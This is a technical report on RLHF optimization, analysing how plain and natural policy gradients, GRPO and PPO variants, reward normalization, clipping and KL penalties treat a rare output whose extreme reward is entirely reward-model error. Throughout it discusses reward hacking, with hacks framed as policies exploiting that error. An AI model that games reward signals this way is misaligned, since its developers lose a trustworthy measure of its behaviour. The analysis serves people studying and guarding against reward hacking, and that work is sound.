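The difference in brackets is the output's advantage, or how much better it scores than the policy's average. The natural gradient moves each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. The plain gradient multiplies the advantage by the output's current probability, so a rare output's logit rises slowly even if its reward is very high.

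To see how slowly, measure time t as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and let the learning rate become very small. Consider a rare output with reward U, when all others have a reward of about 0. Assume that the remaining probability is spread thinly over many outputs, so that none of their logits moves much. The log-probability of the rare output then grows at a rate of about U · π, which means

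dπ/dt ≈ U · π².

The solution is π(t) = π0 / (1 − π0 · U · t). For most of the run the probability hardly changes, and then it shoots up as t approaches 1/(π0 · U), the take-off time. (If a single output held all the remaining probability, its logit would fall as the rare one rose, and the take-off time would be half as long.)

The spike's take-off time is 1/(10⁻⁹ × 1000), or one million units. An output with a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1 takes off after 100 units, when the spike's probability has risen by only 0.01%. The table compares these two outputs with two others from the t⁻³ tail. It treats each output separately and ignores the KL penalty. The units of the two rules are not comparable, so only the order within each column matters.

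| Base probability | Reward | Natural gradient: c at even odds | Plain gradient: take-off time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.14 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.021 | 1,000,000 |

The natural gradient learns the spike first and the ordinary output last. The plain gradient learns the ordinary output early and the spike last.

The gap widens when both outputs belong to the same problem. Suppose β = 0.1 and the ordinary output is useful. Under the natural gradient with η = 0.01, the spike takes over at step 3, when the useful output has gained about 3% in relative odds. Under the plain gradient, the useful output takes off shortly after 100 units and settles at about 99.6% of all answers. This makes every other output, including the spike, about 220 times less likely, so the spike's take-off time rises from one million units to about 220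 million. Both rules optimize the same objective, whose exact optimum puts almost all its probability on the spike. A run of 10,000 units under the plain gradient would end with a useful policy and no sign that further training would eventually produce a bad one.

### What researchers have proved about convergence

Mei and colleagues proved that following the plain gradient eventually reaches the best output. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink at a rate faster than 1/t. The bound is enormous when c is tiny. With the spike's reward rescaled to 1, it is at least 10¹⁸/t. The take-off formula implies a shorter wait of about 2.5 billion steps, but no training run is that long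 either.

Their illustration has three outputs, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 steps. After they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best output and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. The plain gradient favoured that output because it started out five times as likely as the best one, which outweighed its slightly lower reward. Under the natural gradient with the same step size, the log odds of the best output against the second-best would grow by 0.04 per step, and the two would be equally likely after about 40 steps. Cen and colleagues plotted both methods on a problem with the same three rewards and an entropy bonus, and the natural gradient followed a more direct path to the optimum.

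Training can also be slow when no output is rare. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the policy moves through a chain of states and chooses an action in each. No state has more than three actions, and the policy starts by choosing among them uniformly. Plain gradient ascent, even with exact gradients, still needs a number of steps that grows at least exponentially with the length of the task before the average shortfall falls to 0.07. Each main state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places earlier. If one took 1,000 units, the next ones at that spacing would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

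A language model also chooses tokens in sequence, and in RLHF the reward usually comes only at the end. But Li, Wei and colleagues designed their chain to be hard, so ordinary prompts may not contain anything like it. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) traces the slowness to periods when the best action's probability is close to zero, as in the construction of Huang and colleagues.

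A KL penalty changes the speed of learning more than its order. The penalty is an entropy bonus with adjusted rewards, so the theorem of Mei and colleagues for entropy bonuses applies after rescaling. The error then shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t, but the guaranteed rate per step is ηβ times the smallest output probability. In the spike example, this rate is at most one part in a billion. Cen and colleagues show that the natural gradient comes within ε of the optimum in on the order of (1/ηβ) · log(1/ε) steps, a count that barely depends on the number of possible outputs.

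Two results in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concern the KL-penalized objective itself, in the limit of a very small learning rate. One is that, for any policy that writes token by token, including a neural network, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. On a reward scale from −1 to 1, a spike with probability 10⁻⁹ contributes a variance of about 10⁻⁹, so the lower bound on the time is of order 1,000, up to constants. The take-off formula gives one billion on the same scale.

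The other result holds for tabular policies. If the reward model scores one output y far enough above all others, the policy learns y in time at most of order 1/π0(y). Such a reward model is close to the spike example, and the bound depends on the base probability π0(y) in the same way as the take-off time.

### Where a neural network departs from these assumptions

The take-off times for the plain gradient cannot apply literally to a language model, because they assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every complete string. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. With a reward of 1, its take-off time under a tabular policy would be about 10³⁰ units. Real models improve within hundreds of steps because similar answers share parameters. The "ordinary output with a probability of 0.01" is therefore better understood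 as a group of related answers that the network learns together. The spike may or may not belong to such a group.

The natural gradient's guarantees also weaken outside the exact tabular setting. Cen and colleagues show that the algorithm still converges when its reward estimates contain errors, but only to an error floor proportional to the largest error on any single output. If the estimate leaves out the spike, that largest error is 1,000, so the guarantee still holds but allows the final policy to be far from the exact optimum. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the fast rates to policies that are linear in a fixed set of features. Convergence stops at an error that depends on how well the features can represent the solution, and the fastest rate needs further conditions on the features. This result assumes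 fixed features, while a neural network's features change during training.

Some theory of RLHF leaves out the optimization. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much feedback a learner needs, assuming an oracle that returns the exact tilted policy for any reward function. It also assumes bounded rewards and good coverage by the base policy. Its coverage coefficient D² compares the squared error on any single output with the average squared error over the base policy's outputs. If the learner cannot rule out a spike in advance, D² is at least one billion, and so is the corresponding term in the feedback requirement, before other factors. The paper notes that earlier proofs of fast convergence relied on exact or unbiased gradients, or on uniformly accurate value estimates, which are not usually available when training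 from samples.

### Which rule do PPO and GRPO resemble?

Theorists usually group PPO with the natural gradient. Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalization of the natural gradient, and Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that their result helps to explain why PPO works better in practice than the plain gradient. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) makes the connection explicit for the version of PPO that penalizes KL divergence from the current policy, where maximizing the objective for the current batch is equivalent to one step of mirror descent.

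The equivalence requires that PPO maximize that objective before it collects new data, but implementations typically take only a few gradient steps on each batch. The new policy starts out identical to the current one, so at the first step the KL term has zero gradient and the rest of the objective has the plain policy gradient. With a single step per batch, the update is just this plain gradient, and it approaches mirror descent only if the inner optimization runs much longer. GRPO's basic update has the same form, with the group average as the baseline.

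Sampling makes PPO and GRPO resemble the plain gradient more closely. They sample each output y with probability π(y), which supplies the factor π(y) in the plain gradient. To estimate the natural gradient of a tabular policy without bias, they would have to divide each sampled output's advantage by the output's probability, which would give the spike a weight of 10¹². Neither algorithm does this. For a neural network, the full natural gradient also requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* calls impractical for large language models.

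Some methods stay closer to mirror descent. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) trains the network towards a target with the same form as the update derived above, combining the base policy, the current policy and an exponential function of the advantage. It estimates the fit to this target from answers sampled from the current policy, so a rare output with a very high reward would receive its exponential weight only if it were sampled.

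Experiments on real models are consistent with common outputs setting the speed of learning, but they do not distinguish the plain gradient from the natural gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm similar to GRPO. The variance of the reward under the initial policy had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts). But under the natural gradient, expected reward also grows at first at a rate equal to the reward's variance. The two rules differ later, when the natural gradient multiplies the spike's probability by a constant factor at every step and the plain gradient barely changes it.

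### Early stopping and small learning rates

RLHF runs tend to be short, to limit reward hacking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes a few epochs with small learning rates as normal practice, and its main experiments lasted six epochs.

Under the natural gradient, a short run protects against the spike only if the total tilt stays below 0.0207. While ηβk is small, the tilt is about ηk, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it about the same. Over 1,000 steps, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.00002. At that tilt, the policy would have learned almost nothing from ordinary rewards, since an output with a reward of 1 would gain only 2% in relative odds.

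Under the plain gradient, outputs for which π0 · U is well below 1/T are still close to their base probabilities after a time T. A run of 100,000 units would learn the ordinary output, with a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, while the spike's probability would rise by 11% at most. No exact optimum has this pattern for any β, because a tilt that raises the log odds of the ordinary output by 4.6, enough to make its odds even, raises those of the spike by 4,600. The policy from such a run is therefore not a weaker version of the KL-optimal policy.

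This protection depends on the error being rare. For example, a useless output with a base probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2, all of it error, takes off after 5 time units, compared with 100 for the useful output. A run that stops early enough to avoid the error therefore also stops before the policy has learned anything useful.

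## How do practical optimizers treat an extreme reward once it appears?

If a training run samples the spike, the plain gradient multiplies the pull on its probability by its reward of 1,000. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines. These methods instead rescale the reward, compare it with other scores and cap its effect, and in many versions the update no longer depends on the reward's size.

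### A group of eight with one outlier

In the original version of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a group of eight contains the spike and seven answers with a reward of 0. The mean is 125, so the spike lies 875 above it and the other answers lie 125 below it. The standard deviation is

√((875² + 7 · 125²) / 8) ≈ 330.7.

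The spike's advantage is 875/330.7 ≈ 2.65, and each of the other seven answers gets −125/330.7 ≈ −0.38. If the spike's reward is U and the others get 0, the mean is U/8 and the standard deviation is U√7/8, so U cancels and the spike's advantage is √7 whether its reward is 10 or a million. These figures use the definition of standard deviation in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which averages the squared deviations over all eight answers. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, gives 2.47 and −0.35.

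In a group of G answers, a single outlier gets an advantage of √(G − 1), the largest possible for any set of rewards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes when all rewards in a group are nearly equal. It cannot exceed this limit, but a tiny difference in reward can be enough to reach it. In a group of eight, an answer that beats seven identical ones by 0.01 gets 2.65, the same as the spike, and so does a single correct solution among seven wrong ones.

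The answer with the extreme reward still ranks first in its group, and the update raises its probability as strongly as GRPO can raise any answer's. But the spike nearly erases the differences among the other seven answers. If ordinary rewards vary by about 1, an answer that scores one point above another would usually have an advantage about 1 higher. With the spike in the group, that gap shrinks to 1/330, or about 0.003. All seven get an advantage of about −0.38, so the update discourages the best of them about as strongly as the worst. This affects only one group in one step.

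Normalization also delays the spike's take-off. Averaged over many groups, the gradient raises the probability of a rare output that appears alone in its group as if its reward were 2.65. Under the plain gradient, the spike's take-off time therefore rises from one million units to about 378 million. The same rescaling shortens the take-off time of the ordinary output, which has a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, from 100 units to about 38.

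Not every variant divides by the standard deviation. Dr.GRPO skips this step, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this version widely used. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with LOOP, which also skips the division and measures each answer's reward against the average of the others. Hu and colleagues propose normalizing over the whole batch instead.

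| Treatment | Spike's advantage (reward 1,000) | Spike's advantage (reward 1,000,000) | Other answers (reward 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP, group of 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −143 in the same group |
| Dr.GRPO, group of 8 | 875 | 875,000 | −125 in the same group |
| GRPO, group of 8 | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 in the same group |
| Whole batch of 1,024 | 32 | 32 | −0.03 throughout the batch |

Hu and colleagues describe whole-batch normalization as robust to outliers. It does remove the size of the reward, but a single outlier gets an advantage 12 times larger than under GRPO and erases differences among ordinary answers across the entire batch instead of one group. Their own experiment appears to favor their method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model, and KL divergence rose much faster under GRPO than under their method, which they interpret as reward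 hacking. But the two models scored almost the same on a chat benchmark, 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for theirs, so the higher KL divergence is weak evidence of hacking. The reward model was also an ordinary one, with no known extreme outlier.

### Reward scaling and the value function in PPO

PPO implementations can rescale the reward before they compute any advantage. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) shift and scale the reward model so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's answers. A sample of ordinary answers would almost never include one with the extreme reward, so that reward stays enormous after rescaling. Rescaling also leaves the exact KL-optimal policy unchanged, as long as β changes in proportion.

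*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes implementations that scale token rewards within each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If a batch has 27,000 tokens and only the last token of the extreme-reward response has a large reward, that reward becomes about √27,000 ≈ 164, regardless of its original size. The scaling also divides any KL penalties included in the rewards by the same factor.

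Some developers clip rewards. With a limit of 5, the exact optimum for the clipped reward would switch to the spike at β ≈ 0.24 instead of 48. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that clipping can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about very large losses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends loose reward clipping because a good limit is hard to find in a few trials. It also reports that tight limits on the advantage have a similar effect.

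PPO then subtracts a prediction from the reward. The prediction comes from a second network, the value function, which estimates the expected final reward from the text written so far. Since this network was trained only on rewards near 0, it predicts about 0 throughout the spike, and in the simplest setting every token of the spike gets an advantage of about 1,000. *VinePPO* (2024) normalizes advantages to zero mean and unit variance and uses 512 answers per step. If all answers had the same length, normalization would reduce the spike's advantage to √511 ≈ 22.6.

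The value function should eventually learn to expect the high reward, which would remove the advantage. *VinePPO* clips changes in the value prediction at 0.2 per update. That is a large change when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but learning to predict 1,000 would take at least 5,000 updates that included the high reward. Without the clip, the squared error of about a million would dominate the value function's training, and the network might also raise its predictions for similar, ordinary text. If it raised them by 10, ordinary answers would seem 10 points worse than expected even if they hadn't changed.

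### How far one batch can move the policy

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on each batch. For each token, they compute the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. Once the ratio for a token with a positive advantage exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, the token's gradient from the clipped objective drops to zero. The limit is the same for an advantage of 2.65 and one of 1,000. A very large step can still carry the ratio past the limit, and clipping does not reverse the overshoot.

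Clipping's protection depends on the number of tokens in the spike. If the spike were a single token, raising its probability from 10⁻⁹ to one half in steps of 20% would take 110 batches, each of which would have to contain the spike. If it were 100 tokens long and each became 20% likelier, the whole answer would become 1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83 million times likelier, so one batch could raise its probability from 10⁻⁹ to about 8%. A real update would probably fall well short of this, since small learning rates rarely push every token to its limit, but clipping would not prevent a jump this large.

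Some algorithms instead limit how much the probability of the whole answer can change. Petrenko and colleagues describe one, GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of the ratios over all tokens at an upper limit of 1.0004. A 100-token answer can then become at most about 4% more likely per batch, so the spike would need about 500 batches to reach a probability of one half. Petrenko and colleagues also show that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format biases the measured ratio upwards, so tokens that are gaining probability hit their limit too early.

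Gradient-norm clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, which is 1.0 in *VinePPO*, without changing its direction. If the spike supplies most of the gradient, it therefore still supplies most of the update. To estimate its share, suppose that a batch contains 64 groups of eight answers, that ordinary advantages are about 1 in size, and that the gradients of individual answers have equal lengths and unrelated directions. Under Dr.GRPO, the spike accounts for about 87% of the squared length of the gradient. The other seven answers in its group, which the update pushes down, account for almost all the rest, and the 504 answers in other groups account for less than 0.1%. Under GRPO, the spike's share is 7/512, or 1.4%.

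Gradient clipping and whole-batch normalization limit how far an extreme reward can move the policy, but the answer that received it can still determine the direction of the update. GRPO prevents this by scaling each group of answers separately, but this gives trivial differences in other groups the same weight as an extreme one.

### Inside the reward or in a separate loss

PPO implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues do this, as does *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarization. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Without normalization, the two placements give much the same objective. With normalization, the objectives differ because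 everything inside the reward is rescaled, including any KL penalty, while a separate penalty term is not.

When the penalty is part of the reward, a spike with probability 0.001 has a penalized reward of 447 at β = 40. GRPO converts this to the same √7, so the penalty does not affect the spike's advantage until it cancels the whole reward. All outputs then have the same penalized reward, which is the condition that defines the exact optimum. For a single prompt and exact gradients, normalization therefore changes the size of the steps but not the optimum they lead to. Near that optimum, however, the penalized rewards are almost equal, and normalization magnifies the small differences that remain, including sampling noise.

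Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models of different sizes on mathematics problems, and all three collapsed when the penalty was part of the reward. The same models trained successfully when the penalty was a separate term and when there was no penalty. Yao and colleagues argue that, with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's normalization makes it implicitly maximize 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Adding a penalty before normalization distorts that objective and gives all tokens in an answer the same correction. *ARES* (2025) also argues for a separate term, but because merging the penalty into the reward increases the variance of GRPO's advantages.

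With a separate penalty, β no longer competes with a reward of 1,000 but with an advantage of about 2.65. If the penalty's gradient were exact, the two would balance for a rare output when

β · log(π/π0) ≈ 2.65.

At β = 1, the spike would become only about 14 times likelier than under the base policy, whereas the exact optimum for β = 1 puts almost all its probability on the spike. The spike would dominate only at a β of roughly 0.1 or below, compared with 48 for the exact optimum. The same β therefore defines very different objectives, depending on where an implementation applies it.

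GRPO's usual penalty is weaker than this calculation suggests. According to Yao and colleagues, most implementations use a per-token estimate of the divergence whose gradient multiplies the token's update by β · (1 − π0/π). This factor never exceeds β, however large π/π0 becomes. A spike that appears alone in its group gets a push of 2.65 and a pull of at most β, so with β = 0.04 the push is at least 66 times as strong. Hu and colleagues prefer an estimator based on the squared log-ratio, whose pull keeps growing as the output moves away from the base policy.

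The standard penalty on each token also counts only that token's own drift. Yao and colleagues show that in the exact gradient, the penalty on an early token includes the drift of all the tokens that follow, since choosing it makes them possible. If a 100-token spike becomes a million times more likely, with the change spread evenly across its tokens, the penalty on the first token is 13.8 nats in the exact gradient and about 0.14 in the standard version.

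### What a KL target does

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β after each step to hold the divergence near a target:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ), β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

The controller raises β when the divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is too low, by at most 2% per step. Some of their runs aimed at 8 nats. In the spike example, the best policy at that divergence produces the spike in about 42% of answers and corresponds to β ≈ 49. A controller would struggle to hold that value, because lowering β from 60 to 48.3 moves the exact optimum's KL divergence from 0.27 to 9.7 nats, and the rule can make this change in 11 steps. The controller also estimates the divergence from sampled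 answers, so it cannot detect that the spike's probability is rising while the spike is too rare to appear in a batch. If the estimate is below target during that time, the controller weakens the penalty.

*Pixelis* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which varies β between 0.001 and 100 to target a KL of 0.15 nats per token. Over a 100-token answer, that is 15 nats, enough for a policy to write the spike three times out of four.

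The toy model by Kwa and colleagues also has a fixed KL target, and in it optimization is likely to favor reward hacks over quality. A policy can gain reward by making its hacks more severe and offsetting the added KL with lower quality or fewer hacks. With a heavy tail, more severe hacks add little KL. If the tail falls as t⁻³, doubling the error of each hack doubles the reward from hacking but adds only 3 · log 2 ≈ 2.1 nats, multiplied by the small fraction of answers that contain a hack.

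In the spike example, suppose that the quality of ordinary answers follows a standard normal distribution and counts towards the reward. Using a KL budget of 1 nat only to improve quality would raise average quality by 1.41. The policy with the highest reward instead uses almost all of that budget to write the spike in 6% of its answers, and it raises the quality of the rest by only 0.018. The argument therefore holds for the exact optimum under a cap.

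GRPO removes the step that depends on severity. Hacks with rewards of 1,000 and a million get the same normalized advantage, 2.65, so making a hack more severe gains nothing once it is already the best answer in its group. The policy also keeps learning about quality while hacks are rare. If 0.1% of answers are hacks, 99% of groups of eight contain none, and the policy can still learn from quality differences among the ordinary answers in those groups. At a hack rate of 6%, 61% of groups contain no hack.

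Severity still matters when two hacks appear in the same group. With rewards of 1,000,000, 1,000 and six zeros, the larger hack gets a normalized advantage of 2.65 and the smaller one gets −0.38, almost the same as the useless answers. GRPO therefore favours severe hacks over mild ones, but only once hacks are common enough to appear together, and the strength of this preference does not depend on the gap between their rewards. GRPO also continues to reinforce hacks as they become more common. Two equal hacks in a group of eight get 1.73 each, and four get 1 each, so the reinforcement weakens but stops only when all eight answers are hacks.

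Dr.GRPO and LOOP preserve the size of the reward, so the original argument applies to them much better than to GRPO. Ratio and gradient clipping are then the main limits on the effect of an extreme reward. Switching from GRPO to either one for a less biased gradient also restores the incentive to pursue more extreme rewards.

### Do current pipelines still penalize drift from the base policy?

Some recent papers keep the standard KL penalty. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) writes it as a separate term that measures drift from a fixed reference policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a KL penalty in its PPO and GRPO baselines, with PPO's included in the reward, but its proposed method doesn't need one.

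Others weaken the penalty or change what it measures. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the earlier policy was about each token, so the model can explore more freely where that policy was uncertain. In its experiments on a small model, this weighting performed slightly better than a uniform penalty over a wide range of settings but drastically worse at the most extreme one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses β = 0.04 in controlled experiments but measures drift from the policy that generated the current batch. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse. In the paper's language-model runs on school mathematics problems, the penalty weight was 0.001.

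A penalty relative to the latest policy limits how fast the policy moves but doesn't limit its total drift from the base policy. The tilt can therefore keep growing as long as training continues, as it can when the reference policy is repeatedly replaced. Training is then not heading towards the exact optimum for β = 0.04 with drift measured from the base policy.

Some papers drop the KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues include it when they introduce GRPO but leave it out of the objective they train on, and Petrenko and colleagues also write their objectives without it. The comparison by Yao and colleagues suggests there is no general answer to whether the penalty helps. Without it, their 30-billion-parameter model did better on all six mathematics benchmarks than with the usual separate term, while their 4-billion-parameter model did worse on all six.

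Removing the penalty does not make the objective safer, because with β = 0 the policy with the highest expected reward always writes the spike. Only the limits of training, such as finite samples, clipped steps and early stopping, then keep a run away from that policy. Most of these papers, however, reward answers that a program can check, usually with 0 or 1, so no answer can score 1,000. When the reward comes from a learned preference model, Hu and colleagues keep the penalty inside the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, and then normalize the result over the whole batch.

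## How far from the exact optimum do trained policies end up?

A run with limited samples, few steps and rescaled rewards leaves its policy short of the exact optimum, π0 · exp(U/β)/Z. The policy's shortfall on the training objective equals β times its KL divergence from that optimum, so estimating the divergence shows how far the run got.

### The cost of stopping short

This is a rearrangement of the identity for the exact optimum. To derive it, substitute

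log π*(y) = log π0(y) + U(y)/β − log Z

into the definition of KL(π‖π*), multiply by β and rearrange:

β · log Z − ( E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π0) ) = β · KL(π‖π*).

The left-hand side is the policy's shortfall. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same result as a lemma, and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the result to treat log Z as an upper bound on performance.

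Now suppose that training never finds the outputs in some set S, to which the exact optimum gives a total probability of p. The best policy that avoids S gives every other output the probability π*(y)/(1 − p). Wherever this policy has any probability, it exceeds the exact optimum by the same factor, 1/(1 − p). Its KL divergence from the exact optimum is therefore log(1/(1 − p)), and its shortfall is

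β · log( 1/(1 − p) ).

In the spike example at β = 60, the exact optimum produces the spike in 1.7% of its answers, and missing the spike lowers the objective by only 60 × 0.0172 ≈ 1. The loss is small because the KL penalty cancels 16 of the 17 in expected reward that the spike adds. At β = 1, the exact optimum gives all other outputs a combined probability of about e^(−979), so missing the spike lowers the objective by 979, which is its entire value.

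The table covers more values of β. Its last two columns describe a trained policy that never sampled the spike and still equals the base policy.

| β | Spike's share of the exact optimum | Shortfall | KL(π‖π*), nats | KL(π*‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 48.3 | 0.50 | 33 | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 0.986 | 172 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
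| 20 | almost 1 | 586 | 29 | 20.7 |
| 1 | almost 1 | 979 | 979 | 20.7 |

A policy that misses the tail loses almost no proxy reward when β is above about 60, but loses a great deal when β is below about 40. A large shortfall is not evidence of a bad policy, though, because the spike's reward is entirely error. At β = 1, a run that misses the spike scores very poorly on the training objective but gives users ordinary answers.

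The loss from missing a spike also depends on what else the policy has found. If there were two spikes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a reward of 1,000, the exact optimum at β = 1 would split its answers evenly between them. A policy that found only one would lose log 2 ≈ 0.69 from an optimal objective value of about 980, so a run that has found one spike gains almost nothing from finding the other.

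### Two directions of KL divergence

KL(π‖π*) is an average over the trained policy's outputs, so an output it never produces affects the divergence only by making the other outputs slightly too likely. KL(π*‖π) is an average over the exact optimum's outputs, so a missed output contributes its probability under the exact optimum times the logarithm of how many times too rare it is under the trained policy. If the trained policy gives it zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

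The difference is clearest at β = 60. If the trained policy still writes the spike with probability 10⁻⁹, KL(π‖π*) is 0.017 nats and KL(π*‖π) is 0.27. If training has pushed that probability down to 10⁻³⁰, which can happen when other outputs become more likely, KL(π‖π*) is still 0.017 but KL(π*‖π) rises to 1.09. Researchers call KL(π‖π*) mode-seeking, because a policy can make it small by matching a few of the target's peaks, and KL(π*‖π) mass-covering. By the identity above, RLHF minimizes KL(π‖π*), so its objective improves very little when the policy covers the last part of the exact optimum.

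Both directions of the KL divergence are large once the outputs the policy misses make up nearly all of the exact optimum's probability. At β = 20, KL(π‖π*) is the larger of the two. So KL(π‖π*) understates an omission only while the policy covers a good part of the exact optimum's probability.

### Why Z is hard to compute

Both divergences contain log Z, and Z is a sum over every string the model could write. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token strings and about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Sampling from the exact optimum also requires such a sum, because choosing even the next token means adding up the tilted probabilities of all possible continuations, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

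*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies an exception, in which the base model is a Markov chain (each token depends only on the one before it) and the reward adds up over neighbouring pairs of tokens. The sum then reduces to one matrix multiplication per token. Neither assumption holds in RLHF, because a language model conditions on the whole preceding text and a reward model scores the whole answer.

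An alternative is to estimate Z by drawing answers from the base policy and averaging exp(U/β). This estimate is correct on average, but in the spike example it has the same defect as the sampled gradient. At β = 40, Z is 73, but a sample of a million answers gives an estimate of 1 if it misses the spike and about 72,000 if the spike appears once. A developer who got 1 would conclude that the base policy was already optimal, when its true shortfall is 172.

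### Bounding Z and measuring both directions

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a better way to estimate Z. The method writes K answers in parallel, one token at a time. After each token it assigns a weight to every partial answer, copies the promising ones and drops the others. A learned network, the twist function, scores how promising a partial answer is by estimating the average of exp(U/β) over completions sampled from the base policy. The product of the average weights from each step is an unbiased estimate of Z.

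The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the K answers, which makes the average too high. Both bounds converge to log Z as K grows. They get the exact samples by rejection sampling, drawing answers from the base policy and accepting each with a probability proportional to its tilt.

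In one of their experiments, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories wrote ten tokens after "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target kept only continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Plain averaging over the base model's answers generally found none, which left the lower bound on log Z near −36, a value set by the constant (10⁻¹⁶) that the code adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Learned twists made the bounds tight, and this took far fewer samples when the twists also influenced the choice of each token.

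Training those twists took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, about as many outputs as R1-Zero's whole run. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues note that the twists learn nothing until a sample meets the threshold. The spike is thousands of times rarer than these toxic stories, so the method would most likely have learned nothing about it from the same number of samples.

For that reason they compared PPO with other methods on smoother targets, which multiply the base model's probabilities by a classifier's probability instead of applying a cutoff. In this report's notation, U is the log of the classifier's probability and β is 1. On the story and review tasks, each method trained on 2,048 batches of 100 answers, with the best learning rate from a coarse search. Results are averaged over five random seeds. The table lists three of the six methods. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) is trained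 to minimize the mass-covering divergence, and contrastive twist learning is their own method. Each cell gives KL(π‖π*) and then KL(π*‖π), in nats.

| Task | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic story, 20 tokens | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star review, 10 tokens | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Filling a gap of 15 tokens | 19.37 / 14.07 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
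| Filling a gap of 2 tokens | 0.52 / 1.09 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.25 |

The reviews came from GPT2-Medium, and everything else came from the story model. In the gap-filling tasks, the model had to write tokens that lead naturally into a given continuation.

On toxic stories, PPO came closest to the exact optimum π* in KL(π‖π*), the direction it minimizes, but only third closest in KL(π*‖π). A policy that neglects some of the optimum's outputs would show this pattern. If a policy missed outputs holding 62% of the optimum's probability and matched the rest in proportion, its KL(π‖π*) would be 0.98, the same as PPO's, but small errors everywhere could also produce that value. The asymmetry was stronger in the two-token case, where PPO's KL(π*‖π) was twice its KL(π‖π*) and the highest of all six methods. On reviews, PPO had the worst average in both directions, but its results varied so much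 between seeds that the ranking is uncertain.

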